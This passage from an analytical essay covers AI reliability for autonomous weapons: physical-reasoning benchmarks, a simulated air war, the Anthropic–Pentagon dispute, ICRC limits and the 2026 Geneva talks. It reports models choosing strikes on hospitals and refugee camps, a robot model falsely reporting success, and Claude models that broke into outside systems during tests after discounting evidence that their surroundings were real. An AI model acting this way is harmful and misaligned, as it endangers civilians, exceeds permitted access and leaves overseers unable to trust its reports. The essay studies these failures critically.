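| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.6 | 3.8 |
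| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 1.8 | 21.2 |
| Phi 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The four top-scoring commercial models did far better on the frame task than the small open models. Oka concludes that some commercial models are beginning to give substantial answers to both problems.

The scores are weak evidence for that. Oka devised the criteria, and ChatGPT 4o alone scored all the answers, including its own. Oka hid the models' names from it and acknowledges that human raters still need to check the results. The prompt contains no map, so nobody could work out the best route from it, and the points for a good route must have gone to answers that sounded sensible. Because the follow-up was part of the same prompt, no model had to revise an answer it had already given.

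The test's most important limit is that the prompt lists the candidate facts. A model only has to sort ten sentences, whereas Dennett's robots had to find the one that mattered among everything they could have derived. Listing "these men surrendered to an allied patrol an hour ago" in a prompt about the men in the open field would remove most of the difficulty. A better test would give the model the drone's video, the day's radio traffic and several thousand reports, and require it to find the report of the surrender itself.

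Even with a list, ChatGPT 4o's answers differed between trials on one item, whether the flashing windows mattered. That is understandable, since the flashing could come from a fire alarm or a party, and the prompt doesn't provide enough information to decide.

Like Harnad's dictionary, the kluben task defines a word using other words, and the model responds with more words, so the task does not test grounding in Harnad's sense. Because no kluben exists for the word to refer to, a high score shows only that a model can write consistently about a made-up object.

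### Predicting what happens next

A weapon also has to foresee the effects of its actions, which R1 failed to do with the bomb on the wagon. *DominoBench* (Ferrara, 2026) tested this ability in 30 models using drawings of chain reactions. Each drawing shows ramps, dominoes, pendulums and seesaws with people among them, and the question is who dies if person A pushes a ball. Each drawing is paired with another that differs slightly in one measurement. In one pair, a seesaw with a counterweight 1.25 squares wide tips and its spikes kill someone, but when the counterweight is 1.5 squares wide, the seesaw stays still.

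The table shows results for some of the models on 124 drawings. The first two columns give the percentage of drawings in which the model was right about the person whose fate differs between the twins. Guessing would give 50%. The last column gives the percentage of pairs in which the model was right about everyone in both drawings.

| Model | Unaided | With the calculation supplied | Both twins fully right, unaided |
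|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48 | 80 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 59 | 88 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 91 | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 69 | 85 | 24 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 70 | 83 | 34 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 71 | 92 | 34 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 72 | 82 | 34 |

On the full set of 854 drawings, the best unaided score for the deciding person was 75 percent. Four Claude models that answered the full set gave both twins the same answer in at least half of the pairs. They described a plausible chain reaction but missed the change that decided the outcome.

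Ferrara also gave three Claude models a hint that pointed to the deciding step, such as asking whether the ball could outweigh the counterweight. This raised Sonnet 5.5's score from 58 to 73 percent, but Opus 5.5's only from 59 to 65 and Haiku 5.5's from 57 to 59. Because the hint already identifies what is relevant, much of the remaining difficulty must have another cause. A hint that wrote out the calculation helped far more, but it also supplied quantities that no still picture can show, such as the ball's speed, so part of the gain came from new information.

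These drawings are harder than most real scenes, because Ferrara chose measurements close to the point where the outcome changes. Ferrara did not measure how well people do on them. The models also had to work without tools, but a weapon's designers could connect a model to a physics simulator.

The models' overconfidence is a more serious concern. The same four Claude models usually put the deciding person's chance of dying at 80 percent or higher, or at 20 percent or lower, but these confident predictions were right only 59 to 63 percent of the time. A rule to hold fire when the model is uncertain would not have prevented these errors, because the models were confident when they made them.

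*Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (2026) compared V-JEPA2, a video model, with people at predicting physical outcomes. The model was right 73.2 percent of the time and people were right 74.2 percent of the time. But the model's predictions differed from people's in 26.4 percent of cases, while people disagreed with each other in only 4.8 percent. The model did better than people on scenes of objects linking together and worse on falling dominoes. Much of what commanders know from long experience about soldiers' mistakes would not apply to such a model, but an army that knew only the accuracy figures might expect it to fail in the same places as a soldier. Different mistakes can also be useful, because a person checking the model's predictions would catch some errors that a second person would miss.

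### Robots among people

Dissanayake, Heakl and colleagues (2025), in *How Good are Foundation Models in Step-by-Step Embodied Reasoning?*, built FoMER, a test of 1,112 questions about what a robot sees and should do next. The questions cover ten kinds of task, including predicting the next action, assessing risk and moving politely among people. The test scores a model's reasoning separately from its final answer, because a model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

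Of the nine models tested, OpenAI's o4-mini reasoned best, scoring 76 percent for reasoning and 58 percent for final answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better on final answers, at 61 percent. On a subset of 50 questions, three volunteers averaged 84 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 65 percent. The volunteers scored the model's answers and each other's, which could have made them generous to each other, but an automatic judge's scores showed a similar gap, 81 percent to 60 percent.

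All the models did poorly on questions about moving among people and about people and robots handling objects together, both of which depend on social conventions. This is a bad sign for any weapon that has to operate in a street. Gemini did better when it saw more of an event. On questions with video, it scored 52 percent from a single frame, 63 percent from eight frames and 70 percent from the whole video. A weapon that has to recognize surrender would probably also benefit from longer observation.

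Newer models have since replaced all nine, so the 19-point gap describes AI systems as of 2025. Progress since then has been uneven. On Ferrara's drawings, Claude Opus 5.5 did no better unaided than the much older Opus 4.1, while the two newest OpenAI models in the test did much better than the earlier GPT-5.6-Sol, which scored 57 percent. Recent tests of physical reasoning still produce low scores. GPT-6-Astra scored 43.04 on the planning test in *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* (2026), and the best of six models in *TriPhysBench* (2026) correctly answered 50.38 percent of questions about physical events in videos. *PhysVista* (2026) found that models are good at recognizing what is in a scene but only partly understand its physics. These scores leave plenty of room for improvement, but comparing the models with humans requires people to answer the same questions.

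*Foundation Models in Robotics*, a review of 438 papers by Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues (2026), lists a "lack of semantic and physical grounding" among the main challenges of using large general-purpose models in robots. It also lists slow responses, heavy computing demands and unforeseen ways of failing. Speed and computing demands matter for weapons because the strongest models run in data centres. A drone would need a radio link to use one, and an enemy can jam that link. Otherwise, the drone would have to carry a smaller model.

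Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026), in *From Language to Action*, put a language model in charge of a simulated household robot that had to put objects on shelves and swap them. The model had no stored record of the world to update, so it had to track changes using only its running text and its own notes. It could complete structured tasks and adapt its plans, but it sometimes reported success when it had failed. A weapon's program that made the same mistake might report that a building was empty after failing to check one of its floors.

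*Position* (2026), a paper on models that control robots directly from images and instructions, argues that success rates measure both understanding what an instruction refers to and carrying it out physically. A rising success rate therefore doesn't establish that physical reasoning has improved. To test that, testers would have to vary the demands on each ability separately, for example by keeping the objects the same and changing only their weight.

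### Language models that chose civilian targets

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* tested how language models choose targets. Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute placed three off-the-shelf models, GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1, in a simulated air war between six invented nations. In each simulation, one model made the decisions for all six nations over 14 days. Each nation could send messages and take up to three actions a day from a menu of 30. Fifteen of these actions were strikes, five each on military targets, civilian targets, and targets with both military and civilian uses (such as bridges and power stations). The others included peace talks, patrols and sanctions. Drinkall ran 30 simulations per model, ten each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

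| | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one civilian strike | 67% | about 33% | 17% |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Days with a civilian strike, days 1–4 | 6.7% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Days with a civilian strike, days 10–14 | 47.3% | 16.0% | 12.7% |

Even LLaMA-3.1 chose civilian targets in only a small share of its decisions, since six nations taking three actions a day for 14 days could take 252 actions. But each of these choices was a strike on something like a hospital, a school or a refugee camp. All three models chose civilian targets more often as the war went on. The number of civilian strikes varied little by region.

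Drinkall also gave each civilian and dual-use strike an expected number of civilian deaths, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area, based on the deadliest comparable events of the previous ten years. The average rose from 16.5 per strike in the first four days to 27.7 in the last five. Drinkall acknowledges that these figures are useful only for comparing models, because real casualties depend on the time of day, warnings and how many people are nearby.

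The dual-use strikes are harder to judge than the civilian ones because the simulation did not provide the facts needed to decide whether bombing a particular bridge would be lawful.

The civilian strikes seem to reflect a lack of restraint rather than a lack of knowledge. The menu described the refugee camp strike as "causing extensive civilian harm" and the hospital strike as "ending emergency care for the area", so the models did not have to recognize a hospital in an image or discover a hidden fact about it. Their instructions also told them to treat their decisions as having real consequences for human lives.

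The set-up may have encouraged this. The instructions that Drinkall prints never mention the law of war, and half the available actions were strikes. The models were also playing characters, so one that bombed a hospital may have been acting out its part. In the profiles, one nation saw military dominance as the clearest path to security, and another made decisions shaped by anger. To separate these explanations, a researcher could ask the same models whether each strike was lawful, then rerun the simulation with an explicit order to obey the law of war. The study also had no human comparison, so the results don't show whether officers playing the same game would have been more careful.

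A model that had solved both the frame problem and the representation problem could still choose to bomb the hospital. This failure is one of the easier ones to prevent. Arkin's governor could block every civilian strike on this menu with a single prohibition, because the menu labels the targets correctly. On a real battlefield, the governor would have to get those labels from sensors.

More capable models have also given too little weight to available evidence. In September 2026, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* reported that Claude models that broke into outside systems during tests had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

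### The dispute over whether the models are reliable enough

In February 2026 this question became part of a public dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War. Anthropic's chief executive writes in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the department already used the company's models widely for work such as intelligence analysis and planning. According to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026), the company barred two uses, mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, through its contract terms and safeguards built into the models.

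In *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, Amodei writes that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", and that Anthropic offered to work with the department on making them more reliable but the department did not accept. He does not object to autonomous weapons in principle. He calls the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy and grants that fully autonomous ones may prove critical too.

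The department wanted Anthropic to remove both limits and let the military use its models "for any lawful purpose", Fortune reports. On this view, only the law, and not the supplier, should limit how the armed forces use a tool. The German broadcaster DW reported that officials threatened to force the company to comply under Cold War-era legislation. Amodei replied that Anthropic could not "in good conscience accede", according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon’s demands* (2026), and said the department's latest contract language had made almost no progress on either limit.

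The two sides were partly answering different questions, because Amodei's claim is about what the models can do and the department's demand is about who decides how to use them. An official could agree that current models are too unreliable to select targets and still think the military should make that judgement. The department also has a legal reason to care about reliability, because a weapon is hard to use lawfully in places where it cannot distinguish civilians from combatants.

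Anthropic knows its own models well, and it risked government business by taking this position. The test results from later in the year fit its claim, especially the models' confident errors about physical outcomes, though none of those tests measured how well a model selects targets.

The dispute then went to court, where a federal judge ruled for the company in August, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). In September a federal appeals court upheld the department's decision to bar Anthropic from military contracts, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

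Amodei's claim is about weapons that a frontier model would control. It does not apply to the automatic guns that defend warships, which work without a language model and with hardly any common sense.

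## Narrowing the weapon's task so that the problems do not arise

An automatic gun on a warship needs hardly any common sense because people make most of the decisions before they switch it on. They have decided that anything approaching the ship at a missile's speed is a target, that civilians are unlikely to be in the way, and that a sailor will watch and can stop the gun. The program only has to track the object and aim. Having people decide beforehand what is relevant is the main practical answer to Klincewicz's argument that a weapon cannot follow targeting rules without at least approximating solutions to the frame and representation problems.

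The law also gives armies a reason to narrow the weapon's task. According to the ICRC, commanders can assess every possible strike in advance, allowing for changes they could reasonably foresee, only if strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes low. A commander, rather than the weapon, still has to work out which facts matter, but the commander may have hours to think and can ask other people.

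### What each limit removes

A target profile deals mainly with the representation problem, by replacing a legal term such as "military objective" with sensor readings. This works best for objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, fighter jets and warships, because their legal status seldom changes between launch and strike. Engineers then only have to make the program respond to one kind of physical object, and lawyers can decide in advance that objects of that kind are lawful targets. Lawyers could not decide this in advance for a utility truck, because its status depends on who is using it that day.

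Limiting the area where the weapon operates reduces the number of facts that could matter. If a commander picks a stretch of open sea with no civilians, the program does not have to estimate casualties near the target or look for schools and hospitals. It may not have to weigh collateral damage against military necessity either, since the table in Arkin's governor permits an attack at every level of military necessity when there is no collateral damage.

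A short mission makes old information safer to use. After launch, the weapon treats earlier information as still true unless it detects a change, and less can change undetected in ten minutes than in ten hours.

A human supervisor handles the remaining facts. A ship can surrender by lowering its flag, as *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* notes, and a supervisor who sees this can call off the attack even if the engineers never thought about flags. But the supervisor needs a clear picture, a working radio link and time to act. The operator of a gun firing at a missile a few seconds away has little time, and someone watching forty drones may miss the flag.

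The ICRC would also cap the number of strikes a weapon can make. A cap reduces the damage when the other limits fail, although it does not improve the weapon's targeting decisions.

Early AI research succeeded in much the same way. Around 1970, Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU followed typed English orders to move blocks on a simulated table and answered questions about what it had done. It could do this because Winograd had specified everything on the table. Chess is similar, as Klincewicz observes, because its possibilities are well defined and a program can work through them by fairly straightforward deduction. Critics objected that such programs failed outside their small worlds, which was a serious problem for them as models of intelligence but may be acceptable to an army that needs a gun to perform only one task.

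However, nothing could enter SHRDLU's table or a chess game from outside. Ships can enter a patch of sea, so a commander who calls it empty can only mean that it was empty when someone last looked.

### Weapons that already work this way

Navies have used close-in weapon systems, the guns that shoot down missiles near a ship, for decades. Armies have active protection systems, which intercept rockets and other projectiles aimed at a vehicle. The ICRC notes that a human can cancel or suspend attacks by either system. Many other autonomous weapons are fixed in place.

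Some weapons travel to find their targets. Anti-radiation missiles home in on radar signals, and some anti-tank weapons search for armoured vehicles with their own radar. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* gives examples of mistakes such weapons can make: a missile might home in on a civilian radar station, and an anti-tank weapon that responds to sound or ground vibration might hit construction or farm machinery. These mistakes are fairly predictable, so an officer can ask whether anyone is farming in the area, which is much easier to answer than what, out of everything, might matter there.

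Other errors are harder to foresee. A military radar is a lawful target by nature, but the enemy may have put it on the roof of a hospital. A missile that responds only to the radar's signal will attack it just as it would attack one on an empty hilltop. Restricting the type of target therefore helps with distinction much more than with proportionality, which also depends on who is nearby.

Ordinary software faults also remain when the task is narrow. Klincewicz's list of bugs includes an arithmetic error in a Patriot missile battery. The battery was supposed to protect a barracks, which is about as narrow as a weapon's task can be.

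Klincewicz comes close to accepting the practical answer of narrowing the task when discussing weapons sealed off from all communication to keep hackers out. Klincewicz grants that such a weapon might still be usable on stable, predictable battlefields, such as open desert or a body of water, though its tactical value might not justify building it. The remark is about security, but a stable battlefield also leaves fewer unexpected facts for the program to miss. However, a sealed weapon has no supervisor, so only the target profile and the limits on area and time constrain what it attacks.

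### Wood's defence of autonomous weapons

Nathan Wood, who studies the ethics and law of war, thinks critics have paid too little attention to weapons like these. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Wood responds to the objection that autonomous weapons break the rule of distinction because they cannot reliably tell lawful targets from unlawful ones.

In the abstract, Wood accuses critics of defining autonomous weapons too broadly, but the article uses their definition. The UN expert group on these weapons uses a similar one in its draft text, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), which covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. A better version of Wood's complaint is that critics define the weapons broadly and then discuss only the hardest cases. Wood points out that the vast majority of autonomous weapons in use or development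 are meant to destroy equipment. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles, for example, does not have to judge whether its target is a civilian.

Wood also argues that distinction is a rule about attacks. A rifle cannot distinguish between people, so the soldier holding it is legally required to do so. An autonomous weapon that confuses tanks with tractors may be lawful in a desert and unlawful in farmland. This is mostly right, although customary law bans outright any weapon that users cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. Missile defences easily meet both requirements, so this rule does not support a ban on all autonomous weapons.

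Wood's most challenging example is an attack on people in an enemy command centre in a city. Most are soldiers, but five to ten are civilians such as secretaries and cleaners. Wood assumes that up to twenty civilian deaths would be proportionate. The attacker can drop a guided bomb, which would kill everyone inside, or send in a small armed drone that recognizes uniforms well and weapons less well. The drone would probably kill three to five of the civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood concludes that the attacker may use the drone, and that choosing the bomb would be illegal because it would do more harm.

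The ICRC would disagree, largely because it understands "attack" differently. For Wood, the attack is the officer sending the drone against the command centre, and what the drone does afterwards is a process, like the flight of a shell. For the ICRC, each time the weapon selects and strikes a particular person, that is a separate attack and must be lawful. On that view, the officer launches several attacks on civilians and knows roughly how many there will be.

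If the estimates are right, Wood's case for the drone is strong, since fewer people die. But the estimates could come only from tests of how often the drone confuses mops with rifles in buildings like this one. The example also leaves out surrender. A bomb gives nobody time to raise their hands. Soldiers who hear a drone moving through the building and shooting may well raise theirs, and the law then protects them, but a drone that fired at every uniform would kill them anyway. If Wood is right that machines can reliably recognize raised hands and discarded weapons, designers could add this ability, but the drone's task would then be far less narrow than shooting down missiles.

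### When civilians arrive after launch

The limits on area and time depend on how quickly the area can change. Suppose that civilians enter it on average once in ten hours, at random moments. If *r* is the average number of entries per hour and *t* is the length of the mission in hours, the chance that at least one group enters during the mission is

*1 − e^(−rt)*

where *e* is about 2.718. The formula comes from cutting the mission into many tiny intervals, each with a very small chance of an entry, and multiplying together the chances that nobody enters. Here *r* is 0.1. For a mission of ten minutes, *rt* is 1/60 and the chance is about 1.7 percent. For a mission of ten hours, *rt* is 1 and the chance is about 63 percent.

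A larger area has a similar effect. The last column shows the figures for an area ten times as large that civilians enter ten times as often.

| Length of mission | One entry per 10 hours | One entry per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1.7% | 15% |
| 1 hour | 9.5% | 63% |
| 10 hours | 63% | over 99.9% |

Short missions help only if somebody checks the area again before each one. An army that flies sixty ten-minute missions in a row covers the same ten hours, and the chance that civilians enter at some point is still 63 percent. But if they enter once and stay, they would be exposed to the weapon for five hours on average during a single ten-hour mission, compared with about five minutes if somebody checks the area every ten minutes.

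Also, not every group that enters the area would be hit. Suppose one group in twenty has a vehicle that fits the target profile, and a supervisor stops the weapon in four out of five of those cases. There would then be one wrongful strike every 10 × 20 × 5 = 1,000 hours on average, and about a 1 percent chance of one during a ten-hour mission. If the profile were a human shape, every group would fit it, so there would be one wrongful strike every 50 hours on average, and an 18 percent chance of one during a ten-hour mission. This is a good reason to treat weapons that target people differently from those that target vehicles.

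These results assume that the limits fail independently and that the rate of entry stays constant. War can upset both assumptions at once. If fighting drives nearby villagers onto the road, groups may enter six times an hour instead of once in ten hours, and the chance of an entry during a ten-minute mission rises to 63 percent, the same as for a ten-hour mission before. The supervisor is also likely to be busiest at that moment. The attack itself may have caused the villagers to flee, so a commander cannot rely on an average from a quiet week.

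### Measuring how hard a task is

A commander who wants to limit a weapon to easy tasks needs a way to tell which tasks are easy. The ASIMOV benchmarks that DARPA has commissioned are meant to provide one. They are for testers, and the programme will not produce weapons or algorithms, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Wanted* explains. Keller, in *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, compares them to technology readiness levels, a scale from the 1970s that officials still use to describe how mature a technology is.

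With a scale like this, a military might certify a weapon for open sea but not for harbours, and a commander would not have to rely on the maker's description. Keller describes a 24-month programme, and the contracts date from December 2024, so the programme should finish around the end of 2026. No results appear to be public yet.

The harder part will be rating situations that contain something the testers did not think of. A benchmark can count civilians, buildings and minutes since the last check, so it would probably rate a hundred men in an open field with no houses nearby as an easy case. If the men had surrendered an hour earlier, the case would be hard, but nothing visible in the field would raise its difficulty score. A rating can also go out of date during a mission, because it applies to the situation at the time of the assessment.

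### The limits that the Red Cross proposes

The ICRC wants a treaty to set fixed limits on autonomous weapons. Its position paper, published in October 2025 and reissued that December, calls for a ban on weapons whose effects users cannot adequately understand, predict and explain, and on those that target people directly. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, and only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. The treaty would also limit how long a weapon is active, how far it ranges and how many strikes it makes. A person would have to be able to supervise it and switch it off in time. If that is not feasible, the weapon would need a reliable way to destroy or disable itself.

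Klincewicz's sealed weapon in the desert might satisfy these terms if it attacked only tanks and shut itself down afterwards. Wood's drone would not, because it targets people and there are civilians in the building. Wood agrees that a weapon without limits on area and time could be a grave danger, but would let the commander set the limits in each case, so that a vital mission could justify a risk that would be unacceptable elsewhere. The ICRC's rules would prevent some lawful and even humane attacks, but they are easier to check.

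The ICRC names weapons that use machine learning as likely examples of unpredictable ones, which may work against the rest of the proposal. The worry is reasonable for a system that keeps learning after launch. But a trained network that no longer changes may be better than a handwritten profile at telling a tank from a tractor, and testers can measure how often it goes wrong in a particular setting. A treaty that excluded all weapons using machine learning would rule out one of the best tools for recognition.

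The ICRC's strongest evidence that limits on use can fail is the history of landmines. A mine responds only to pressure or proximity, so it doesn't have to work out which facts are relevant. It still kills civilians, because anyone can step on it and it may stay active for years. States restricted mines in 1980 and added rules on fencing, monitoring and active life in 1996. Most of them then decided that this was not enough for mines triggered by people and agreed to ban those in 1997, though anti-vehicle mines remained legal.

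Another treaty shows that states can also write a narrow task into law. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans weapons that scatter many small bombs, but exempts those with fewer than ten, provided that each bomb detects and engages a single target object and can destroy and deactivate itself.

Meanwhile, military practice is moving away from narrow tasks. The ICRC describes growing investment in swarms, in AI for targeting, and in loitering munitions that attack instead of defending a fixed point. It expects these trends to lead armies to use autonomous weapons against more types of target and in more situations. The task of the drone swarm near Bakhmut was already far from narrow.

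### The Geneva conference of November 2026

States had a chance to begin turning such limits into law in November 2026, at a conference in Geneva to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The treaty has 128 member states and already includes separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. An expert group had spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons and adopted them by consensus on September 4, according to a United Nations transcript.

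Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that states start negotiating binding rules. The conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The expert group will draft the accord in 2027 and 2028, Jurist reports, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be legally binding.

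The governments were divided mainly over whether the existing law of war is enough:

- **United States:** It preferred voluntary norms. The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026), citing Reuters, reported before the meeting that Washington wanted five years of work on a non-binding text.
- **Russia:** It argued that existing law already covers these weapons, and it raised procedural objections.
- **Israel:** It also considered existing law sufficient, according to the same Reuters report.
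- **Türkiye:** In a statement on the expert group's report, recorded by the United Nations, it opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty. It added that references to human control should not mean constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.
- **France and Germany:** Both joined a group of 50 states that asked for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian report. The United Kingdom did not join.

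The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. But the convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text changed during the last night. At about two in the morning, it still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both wordings, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that wanted a treaty and criticized the outcome, but ABC News and Jurist also report the weaker mandate.

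The lost phrase matters because limits on targets, area and time are restrictions of this kind. The ICRC believes that many of these limits already follow from existing law. This supports the American and Russian position less than it might seem to, because the ICRC also notes that states disagree about what existing law requires. A government that accepted the ICRC's reading would give up little by writing the limits down, so the resistance to doing so suggests that some major arms producers either reject that reading or want to keep the question open.

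For now, each military largely decides how narrow a weapon's task must be. A commander who extends a mission from ten minutes to ten hours breaks no agreed time limit, although a resulting attack may still be unlawful. Any binding protocol in 2028 would again need the consent of the states that resisted one in 2026.
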